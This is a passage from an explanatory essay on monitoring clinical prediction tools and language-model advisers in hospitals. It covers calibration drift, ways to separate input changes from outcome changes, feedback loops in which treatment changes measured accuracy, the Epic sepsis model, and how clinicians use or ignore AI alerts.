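| D: outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

System A's later intercept was −0.36. If that intercept and the slope of 0.71 describe the same fitted line, about 65% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% had the event, as did about 8% of patients with a predicted risk of 5%.

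Calibration clearly worsened first in systems A and B, where AUC had hardly changed after six months. System D fits this pattern less well, because its AUC had already fallen by 0.03 while the confidence interval for its calibration slope still included 1.

Kopanitsa also tested which signals moved with the calibration slope. The standardized coefficient for missing inputs ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems. For patient demographics it ranged from −0.03 to −0.06, and Kopanitsa could not distinguish it from zero in any system. A change in the outcome's frequency was modestly associated with calibration in the two acute-care systems. In pooled models that left out one system at a time, workflow signals added 0.21 to 0.28 to the explained variance, and population signals added 0.05 to 0.07.

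These are associations from one organization. The figures are monthly, so each system supplies only about 18 to 24 data points. Gaps, delays and miscalibration all grew over the same period, and something else, such as an overstretched ward, could have caused all three. The population measures were also limited to demographics, outcome rates and whatever case-mix data were available. The study is therefore a good reason to watch the data feed closely, but it provides only weak evidence for ruling out a change in patients.

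The Veterans Health Administration study has the advantage that no software change can explain its rise in false alarms, because Kolla and colleagues recalculated all the scores with the model's original coefficients. Their data covered 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. AUC stayed stable, but the predicted risks became inaccurate among the patients at highest risk, where accuracy matters most.

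The timing is harder to explain. About 18% of flagged patients were admitted or died in each of the first three years, 2016 to 2018. The figure fell to 15.7% for scores from December 2019, and fell again the next year. Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the pandemic. But the 90 days after a December 2019 score were nearly over when the pandemic disrupted American hospitals in mid-March, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain most of the first drop. A change in care or record-keeping could also have contributed, and the study did not measure whether the link between inputs and outcomes had changed.

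The AUC can even rise while a tool gets worse at the task it is used for, so checking the AUC alone can miss the decline. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and run on the next six years of data. Its AUC rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 was measured on the training data, where any model's error tends to be lowest, so drift does not account for the whole increase.

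### Results by subgroup

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. If accuracy drops from 85% to 65% in a group that makes up 5% of patients, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

Checking each group separately would reveal this, but the groups quickly become small. With 20 cases, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of 8 percentage points. A hospital that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm per round of tests if nothing has changed. A large health system and many years of data help. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a study of surgical risk models across the veterans' hospitals that checked them quarterly by race and sex over ten years.

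There is also no agreement on how large a fall should trigger action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that monitoring is widely recommended but that standards for metrics, thresholds and review frequency remain incomplete. A hospital should therefore choose its groups and thresholds before it looks at the results.

### Have the inputs changed, or their link to the outcome?

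When checks on fresh cases confirm that the tool has become less accurate, the cause may still be unclear. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that changed inputs, changed outcome rates and a changed link between inputs and outcomes can all produce similar falls in accuracy. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, provide a way to separate the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed link. They designed it for a model moved from its training population to another, but it works equally well for comparing early and late patients at one hospital.

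The method only compares kinds of patients who appear in both periods, because one can't tell whether the link has changed for any others. Here is an invented example.

| Patients | Early share | Late share | Early error rate | Late error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 40% | 12% | 15% |
| Elderly | 20% | 40% | 27% | 30% |
| Cancer ward | 0% | 20% | none seen | 40% |

1. Measure the tool's error rate in each period. Here it is 15% early and 26% late.
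2. Train a second model to guess, from the inputs alone, whether a case is early or late. With equally many cases from each period, an ordinary patient has a 1/3 chance of being late and an elderly patient a 2/3 chance. A cancer patient is certainly late.
3. Weight each early case by its probability of being late, and each late case by its probability of being early. Both periods now have the same mix of two ordinary patients to one elderly patient, with no cancer patients.
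4. Calculate the error rates again with these weights. They are 17% early and 20% late.
5. Take the differences along the chain from 15% to 17% to 20% to 26%.

The first 2 points come from a larger share of difficult patients of the kinds already seen in the early period. The next 3 come from a change in how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes, since the mix of patients is the same on both sides of that comparison. The last 6 come mainly from patients who were rare or absent in the early period.

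In symbols, let P be the early period, Q the late one and S the shared mix, and let R(x) be the expected error for a patient with inputs x. The total rise in error is then

(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The weights in step 3 give each x a share of the mix proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are its frequencies in the two periods. Real patients have too many inputs for a table, so the method uses a second model to estimate the weights. Cai and colleagues say the border between the first and last terms is somewhat arbitrary, so it is safest to treat both as effects of changed inputs.

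The researchers tested the method on problems whose cause they knew. They trained one model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job, and its accuracy dropped from 70% in that state to 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a changed link between the model's inputs and employment, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the loss of accuracy to unfamiliar cases, and training on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%.

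The education example shows that an apparent "changed link" can come from an input nobody recorded. Two people with identical records had different chances of employment because the records left out education. If the records had included it, the same difference would have counted as a change of inputs.

The method also assumes that the tool stayed the same. If the vendor changed the software between the two periods, the effect would mostly appear as a changed link, as would the effect of a new definition of sepsis or of treatment prompted by the tool's alerts. A broken laboratory connection would instead appear as a change of inputs. The earlier checks therefore have to come first.

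### Comparing the old tool with an updated one

Comparing the tool with a retrained version on the same new patients gives further evidence. If the retrained version does much better, the tool's decline is not simply due to those patients being harder to predict.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* made this comparison on past data. The unchanged model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while that of a version retrained weekly fell from 0.851 to 0.838. Retraining therefore prevented about three quarters of the fall, and the rest may reflect patients who had become harder to predict. The difference was greater for forecasts of bed demand, where the 2024 error was 10.6 for the unchanged model and 1.78 for the retrained one.

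A hospital may not need to retrain a model often. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarizes a study of a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterization, a procedure in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. Over six years the original model came to overpredict the risk. A system that monitored the model and selected updates triggered one retraining and two recalibrations, which adjust the predicted risks without rebuilding the model. The updated model was better calibrated than the original. The study compared only the models' predictions, so a change in how doctors used them can't explain the improvement.

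A failed update proves much less than a successful one, because an update can fail when the new data are too few or misleading, even if the old tool has declined. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* found that refitting a score on 250 new cases lowered its AUC by about 0.04, since those cases typically included only 19 to 27 suicide attempts. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports a simulation in which a model that predicts deaths in intensive care lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

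### When the provider changes a language model

Someone who uses a language model over the internet can't freeze the software. The provider may replace the model, alter its hidden instructions or move it to different hardware without changing the product name or telling anyone, and the hospital's own change log won't show these changes.

A replay test can still help, but it needs a control because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study that put the same radiology exam questions to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in sessions several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. To interpret that figure, one would need to know how often the model changes its answer within a single day and how many of the changes between sessions were corrections. A better replay test is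 to ask each question several times per session and check whether answers differ more between sessions than within them.

Even this can miss a fault that affects only some requests. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Users had been complaining since early August that Claude's answers were getting worse, and at first the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. By late August they had become frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation, which found three separate faults:

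- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts.
- A misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions.
- A change to the code that selects each next piece of text triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips.

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. That share rose to 16% in the worst hour after Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so one user could get a run of bad answers while another noticed nothing. At a rate of 0.8%, a replay test of 100 independent questions would have a 45% chance of missing the faulty servers.

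Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline too, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Complaints jumped on the day of the traffic change, but the company did not immediately connect the two. It denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. The users were right that something had gone wrong but could not have identified the cause from the answers alone. A hospital that relies on such a service should keep the time, model name, input and output of every request, so it can compare its bad cases with the dates of any fault the provider later admits.

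## Can a tool look worse only because people act on it?

Checks on new cases compare a tool's predictions with what later happened to the patients. But if a doctor sees an alert and treats the patient in time, the patient stays well and the alert counts as a false alarm. This is an example of performativity, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome it predicted.

Suppose that the patients a sepsis alert flags have a 40% risk of septic shock, and that early treatment halves it. In the first year, doctors distrust the alert and treat only 10 of every 100 flagged patients early. Of those 10, 2 go into shock, as do 36 of the other 90, for a total of 38. In the second year, doctors treat 80 of every 100 early. Of those 80, 16 go into shock, as do 8 of the other 20, for a total of 24. The tool's precision, meaning the share of flagged patients who go into shock, has dropped from 38%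 to 24%. But the tool and the patients' untreated risk haven't changed, and doctors are preventing 14 more cases of shock per 100 flagged patients.

The reverse can happen too. If the doctors lose interest and go back to treating 10%, precision returns to 38%. A manager who watched only precision would think the tool had improved, when in fact people had stopped using it.

If p is the untreated risk among flagged patients, e the share of events that treatment prevents and t the share of flagged patients who are treated, precision is p × (1 − e × t). A hospital that knows e from a clinical trial and t from its own records can calculate p from the precision it observes. If treatment prevents 50% of events and 80% of flagged patients are treated, a precision of 24% implies an untreated risk of 0.24 / 0.6 = 40%, the same as before, so the tool has not got worse. A precision of 18% would imply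 an untreated risk of 30%, a drop that treatment can't explain.

Retraining the tool on the second year's records would harm patients. The new version would estimate such patients' risk at 24%, and if the alert threshold is 30%, it would stop flagging them. Doctors would then treat fewer of them early, and up to 40% would go into shock.

### Telling successful treatment from drift

The share of all events that the tool flags can help to separate the two. If the example also includes 900 unflagged patients each year, of whom 45 (5%) go into shock, the tool flags 38 of the 83 patients who go into shock in the first year (46%) and 24 of 69 in the second (35%). Its AUC, with the alert scored as yes or no, falls from 0.70 to 0.63. In the Veterans Health Administration, by contrast, precision fell but the share of all events that occurred among flagged patients held steady, so successful treatment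 of those patients probably explains little of that decline.

Kopanitsa's intensive-care system is harder to judge. Over time it began to overestimate high risks, possibly because doctors acted on high scores. But it also began to underestimate low risks, and treating high-risk patients can't explain that unless it drew staff away from the other patients.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy. They recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because if adherence is high, apparently poor accuracy could be a sign of success.

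### When a harmful tool looks accurate

Acting on predictions can also make a harmful tool look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best prospects, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

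Suppose that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive with it and 20% without it. The two groups are equally large, and everyone used to get radiotherapy. If the hospital starts using the model to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors, the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The predictions look better because more of the patients with a poor prognosis now die.

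A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before and which patients the model selects for treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple case.

| Whom doctors treat on the model's advice | Before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |
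| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with good prospects | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with good prospects | Everybody treated | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Few hospitals meet those conditions, and drift can also change the AUC. Still, the table gives good reason not to treat a rise in AUC as success.

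Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. We should therefore expect a tool that works to lose some calibration, and a hospital that treats every such loss as a fault may switch off a useful tool.

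Retraining can entrench a harmful prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Without it, this patient and others like him die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival, so the hospital would go on refusing ECMO even if the technology had improved enough to save such patients.

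### What to monitor instead

To find out whether the tool itself has changed, a hospital needs to estimate what would have happened under a fixed treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a tool that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician sees the predicted risk and either schedules a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge or sends the patient home without one.

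They distinguish the tool's observational predictive values, which are calculated directly from the records, from its causal ones, which are the values one would see if every patient had received the same treatment a. The positive predictive value is another name for precision, and the negative predictive value is the share of patients with a negative prediction who don't have the event. The causal positive predictive value is therefore the probability that Y(a) = 1 among patients for whom the tool predicts an event under a. In the sepsis example, the causal value without treatment is 40% in both years, while the observational value falls from 38% to 24%. If clinicians tend to treat high-risk patients, the observational positive predictive value is too low and the negative one too high.

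Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because doctors choose whom to leave untreated. Suppose 200 patients are flagged, and without treatment half have a 50% risk of shock and half have a 30% risk. Doctors treat 90 of the 100 sicker patients and 70 of the 100 milder ones. Among the 40 left untreated, 5 sicker and 9 milder patients go into shock. That is a rate of 35%, but the rate would be 40% if all 200 went untreated. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by weighting each patient by one divided by the chance that a patient like them would get the same treatment decision. Each untreated sicker patient then counts as 10 patients and each untreated milder one as 3⅓, which gives 50 + 30 = 80 events among 200 patients, or 40%.

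The correction works only if the records contain everything that affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome, and if every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. If the doctors had treated all 100 sicker patients, no one could tell from the records what would have happened to those patients without treatment. Feng and colleagues note that this problem becomes more likely as a tool becomes more accurate, so the tools that doctors have most reason to follow can be the hardest to monitor.

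Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for raising an alarm:

- Average predictive values: the causal values must stay above set thresholds. This is easy to interpret, but it can miss a failure in a small group.
- Predictive values by subgroup: the same test applies to each group chosen in advance. It can find local failures, but it needs more data to set the thresholds and must allow for the larger number of tests.
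- Overconfidence: predicted risks must not be more extreme than the true risks, beyond some tolerance, for any kind of patient. This test needs no inverse weights, but an alarm may mean only that the tool was never well calibrated for some small group.

The researchers tested each criterion on two kinds of simulated data. In the observational data, clinicians followed the tool's recommendations closely. In the randomized data, follow-up appointments were assigned at random, with odds that favored the recommendation less strongly. After 500 patients, the link between patients' characteristics and readmission suddenly changed by 10 or 20 percentage points, either for everyone or for a subgroup. They set the alarm limits to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

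A naive monitor, which used the raw observational values, detected the change fastest when it affected everyone but was among the slowest in some other settings. Part of its speed was spurious, because the raw positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began using the tool, before anything had gone wrong. The same bias could set off false alarms when the tool was stable.

Among the methods that corrected for treatment, the overconfidence test consistently detected the change best, even though the researchers had set the alarm limits in a way that helped the other two. Randomized data sped up detection only when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, who were scarce in the observational data, and slowed it when the change affected patients without one. Feng and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence test on ordinary records is a reasonable choice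 for this tool. Their simulations assumed that the records included everything that influenced the clinicians, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a real hospital.

### Using the treated patients in a trial

Hospitals often give an intervention to everyone above a risk cutoff, which leaves no comparable untreated patients to reweight. A trial that randomizes the intervention solves this, because its control group shows how well the tool predicts outcomes without treatment. But the usual analysis then ignores everyone in the treatment group. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, propose a way to use those patients too:

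1. Use the control group to train a model that estimates each patient's risk without treatment.
2. Weight the treated patients by that risk. A treated patient with an estimated risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a patient with the event and 0.7 of a patient without it.
3. Make a second estimate from what actually happened to the treated patients, corrected for the treatment's estimated effect on patients like them.
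4. Average the two resulting AUCs, then combine the result with the control group's AUC in proportion to the size of each group.

They applied this to a trial in which the University of Michigan's medical center randomized 1,518 discharged patients to receive check-in phone calls or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a readmission model from Epic was better than LACE, the score it was already using. The usual analysis needed over 1,000 patients, including 423 controls, for an 80% chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage, while the new method needed 200.

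The fivefold saving calls for some caution, because a sample of 200 from this trial would include only about 84 controls for estimating the untreated risks. Detecting a difference more often also doesn't prove that the estimate is right. Simply averaging the two groups' AUCs needed only about 500 patients, yet that average is biased. Better evidence comes from a simulated trial of two drugs, based on data on urinary infections. Laboratories had tested each infection against both drugs, so Chen and colleagues knew the correct ranking of 31 models. Their method ranked the models more accurately than the usual analysis in samples of up to 1,000, though the advantage shrank as samples grew. The method requires random assignment and good estimates of both the untreated risk and the treatment effect. A trial can also randomly withhold the tool's advice, but that measures the effect of the advice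 on decisions and outcomes.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model would have flagged 18% of the hospitalized patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

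Van Amsterdam and colleagues say this validation might look different in light of performativity, since successful treatment could have lowered the AUC. That seems unlikely here, because *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2021 study left out the hospitalizations in which the model could have triggered alerts.

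Kamran and colleagues found that clinicians' actions had made the model look better than it was. The model's inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture often suspects sepsis already. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers therefore scored the model on 77,582 hospitalizations with three cutoffs.

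| Predictions included | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the model could not identify patients whom clinicians didn't already suspect of having sepsis. The last drop was partly because sepsis is harder to predict earlier, when there are fewer data. The AUC of a simple comparison model that didn't use clinicians' orders also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51). But the Epic model's fell by 0.15, which is consistent with it relying on clinicians' suspicions. If doctors started to wait for the alert before ordering cultures, a model like this would lose useful information and become less accurate because of a change in how people worked.

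Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organizations with different workflows had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. This could also be true, because an alert can prompt doctors to act sooner even if it gives them no new information. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics.

In 2022, Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model, which uses a different type of model and can be tuned on each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that by August 2025 the new version was in use at 731 hospitals in 95 organizations, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. They tested both on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version's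 AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted just the predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The AUC also depends on the method of scoring. Those AUCs come from scoring each hospital stay as a whole. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction separately, by whether the patient developed sepsis later in the stay, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.83. A hospital that switched methods between two years could record a decline even if the tool performed just as well.

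Performativity may also have affected these results. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had organ dysfunction and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both makes the patient more likely to meet this definition and the alert more likely to count as correct. Only the new version's alerts reached doctors during the study, while the original ran silently, so this effect would favor the new version. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the new version's accuracy, but note that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch. That is reassuring, though the rate could also have stayed the same because early treatment prevented some cases while extra cultures and antibiotics added others. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on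 the alerts for patient care.

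## How can one tell whether people are using the tool differently?

If the tool's accuracy has not changed, a hospital should look at what doctors do with its output. Most record systems log some of these actions automatically, but every common measure can change even when doctors treat the advice exactly as before.

| Measure | What it counts | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening rate | Cases in which someone opens the tool's output | A redesign that shows the output automatically |
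| Acceptance rate | Outputs after which someone clicks "accept" or takes the advised action | More cases in which the person would have acted anyway |
| Override rate | Alerts that someone dismisses or doesn't follow | More false alarms, or the same alert appearing again |
| Time spent | Seconds between the output and the response | Faster software, interruptions, familiarity with the patient |
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the output | Better doctors or a better tool, who would agree more often anyway |

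The Kenyan adviser described earlier shows how much the opening rate depends on design. Penda Health, the clinic network that runs it, introduced it in 2024 as AI Consult. As *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* explains, the first version was a button in the patient's record, so "use" meant a click. The 2025 version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes an important field. A chart of usage across both versions would show a jump caused by this change, whatever clinicians thought of the advice.

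### Agreement is not reliance

Without the tool's advice, the doctors at the invented hospital would have given the same answer as the tool for 74 of the 100 patients. They adopted the tool's answer for 16 of the other 26, so their final decisions matched its output 90% of the time, although the advice changed only 16 decisions. After the doctors had become better at spotting sepsis, they disagreed with the tool about 20 patients and adopted its answer for 12 of them. Agreement rose to 92%, while reliance, the share of disagreements in which the doctors adopted the tool's answer, fell slightly from 62% to 60%.

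Experiments avoid this problem by recording people's answers before they see the AI's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's prediction and its stated confidence, gives a final answer, learns whether she and the AI were right, and then rates her trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 split the decision into steps in this way. Their review excluded studies that measured only how often people agreed with the AI or switched answers.

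A clinic can rarely ask for two answers per patient, but it can run the tool silently for some staff. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 Penda clinics access to AI Consult. The tool shows a green mark for no concerns, a yellow one for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. For the other half, it ran in the background and logged the warnings it would have shown.

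The researchers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At the start this was 35% to 40%, about the same as among clinicians who had never seen a warning, which means the warnings were changing very little. Without that comparison, a manager could easily have seen that over 60% of visits ended without a red warning and taken it for good compliance.

### Why clinicians left warnings unresolved

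Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons for an unresolved warning: the clinician didn't see it, didn't read it, or read it and decided not to follow it. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software responded slowly when many people used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes late, so a warning about a drug could appear after the patient had gone to collect the drug.

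Penda made the software faster and asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Colleagues coached them, and managers told each clinician how her rate of unresolved warnings compared with others'. That rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. Coaching probably helped, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the faster software.

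Part of the fall came from clinicians triggering fewer initial warnings. The share of visits that began with a red warning dropped from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group, so a more lenient threshold can't explain the drop. Applying Kitagawa's averaging to these rounded figures attributes about 7 points of the fall to fewer initial warnings and about 10 to clinicians correcting more of them. The split is rough because a visit can end in red without starting in red.

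The quality of care also improved. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool found 4% fewer treatment errors in the tool group during the first month and 13% fewer afterwards. The first difference could easily be due to chance. The language model, GPT-4o, stayed the same throughout, although Penda adjusted the model's instructions during the first month. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from how the clinics used the model. OpenAI, which made the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

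Not everyone responded to the coaching. The clinicians who resolved the most warnings went from leaving 20% unresolved to leaving none, while those who resolved the fewest began leaving more unresolved again toward the end.

### When is an override a mistake?

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of studies of older alert systems, in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. These rates don't show whether the clinicians were wrong to override them. Suppose the share of alerts that are false alarms rises from 40% to 60%. Doctors who override every false alarm and nothing else will go from overriding 40% of alerts to 60%, though they are using the tool perfectly. Doctors who dismiss 60% of alerts at random will have the same override rate.

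Someone therefore has to judge a sample of the overrides. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found a meaningful treatment error in 68% of visits where a treatment warning stayed red, compared with 34% where the tool flagged no treatment problem. The treatment warnings were informative, but about a third of the ones that clinicians left unresolved concerned treatment the physicians considered acceptable. For diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever color the tool showed, so ignoring a red warning did not measurably increase errors. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, which makes all these percentages less certain.

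Counting rejections can also mislead when advice has several parts, because a clinician can follow only some of them. In the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the officers rejected the advice entirely after only 23% of the red alerts that experts reviewed, but the experts considered 72% of the responses unjustified. Most of the responses they criticized must therefore have followed the advice at least partly, and a count of rejections would have missed them.

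Unlike the earlier rollout, which included coaching, the trial also added no incentives to follow the advice. This may help explain why treatment failure did not differ significantly among the 9,691 patients. Even if clinicians had used the tool better, the trial might not have detected a difference in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, because simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in those would take more than 100,000 patients.

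### Harmful advice that reached the notes

Misuse is hard to measure for the same reason that reliance is. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied the first version of AI Consult in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026). Doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which a clinician had pressed the button. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of these the final notes reflected it fully or partly. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all visits, including 362 in which they kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

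Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%), which would mean they were very bad at telling the two apart. But the percentages have different denominators. The 58% is a share of the visits with harmful advice, while the 22% is 118 of the 547 visits in which the clinician's first notes already contained a safety problem.

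The 58% may also include cases in which the advice had no influence. In an audit of the cases reviewers flagged as major safety concerns, most involved omissions by the tool, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. If that treatment stays in the notes, the clinician appears to have adopted harmful advice, when she would have made the same mistake without the tool. The failure to correct her is a fault in the tool, but it isn't evidence of misuse.

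### An accurate tool that fewer doctors open

Use of a tool can fall by more than half while its output remains good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell steadily from 68% to 30%. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

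A decline in the tool probably doesn't explain this, because if the sample came evenly from all four weeks, at least 49 of the 50 outputs from the second half were appropriate.

Each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes the overall fall in use to this fatigue. But doctors also got tired during the first week, so fatigue within a shift can't by itself explain a decline over four weeks unless the shifts became longer or harder. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the tool was worth opening. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that doctors were choosing when to use it. To tell whether the fall in use did any harm, someone would have to review the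 decisions doctors made without the tool.

SHAKED and the three Kenyan studies each observed different links between the tool's output and the patient's outcome.

| Study | Tool's output | Clinicians' response | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAKED, as summarized by Yesil | Ratings of 100 outputs | Whether doctors opened the tool | Length of stay in two units |
| Agweyu and colleagues, safety study | Ratings of advice in 1,469 visits | Changes between first and final notes | Case reviews, with no comparison group |
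| Korom and colleagues | Internal review of red warnings | Unresolved warnings, with and without the display | Phone calls after eight days |
| Agweyu and colleagues, trial | Ratings of 1,000 red alerts | Full, partial or no adoption, and whether it was justified | Treatment failure within 14 days in two groups |

None of the studies recorded what clinicians had decided before the advice appeared. The first notes in the safety study come closest, but a clinician may have had a plan that she hadn't yet written down.

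### Too many alerts

People may start to ignore a tool because of other alerts they receive. Ancker and colleagues used records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York to test two explanations of "alert fatigue". One is overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it.

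The records fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu shots showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, and later in the season more patients had probably had the shot elsewhere.

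Acceptance of a sepsis alert could therefore fall because the hospital has added alerts about other things. If each added reminder causes a 30% drop in acceptance, going from three reminders per visit to five would roughly halve it (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The relationship may not be causal, though, because clinicians whose patients trigger many reminders could differ from their colleagues in other ways.

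Repeated reminders also distort the override rate. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder for a patient overrode 88% of its repeats that year. The log may therefore record one decision, possibly a correct one, as five overrides. Counting each reminder once per patient would avoid this.

Other evidence does suggest that people respond less to alerts and prompts as they see more of them. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that responses to AI prompts declined over a sequence of colonoscopies. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10, though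 the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

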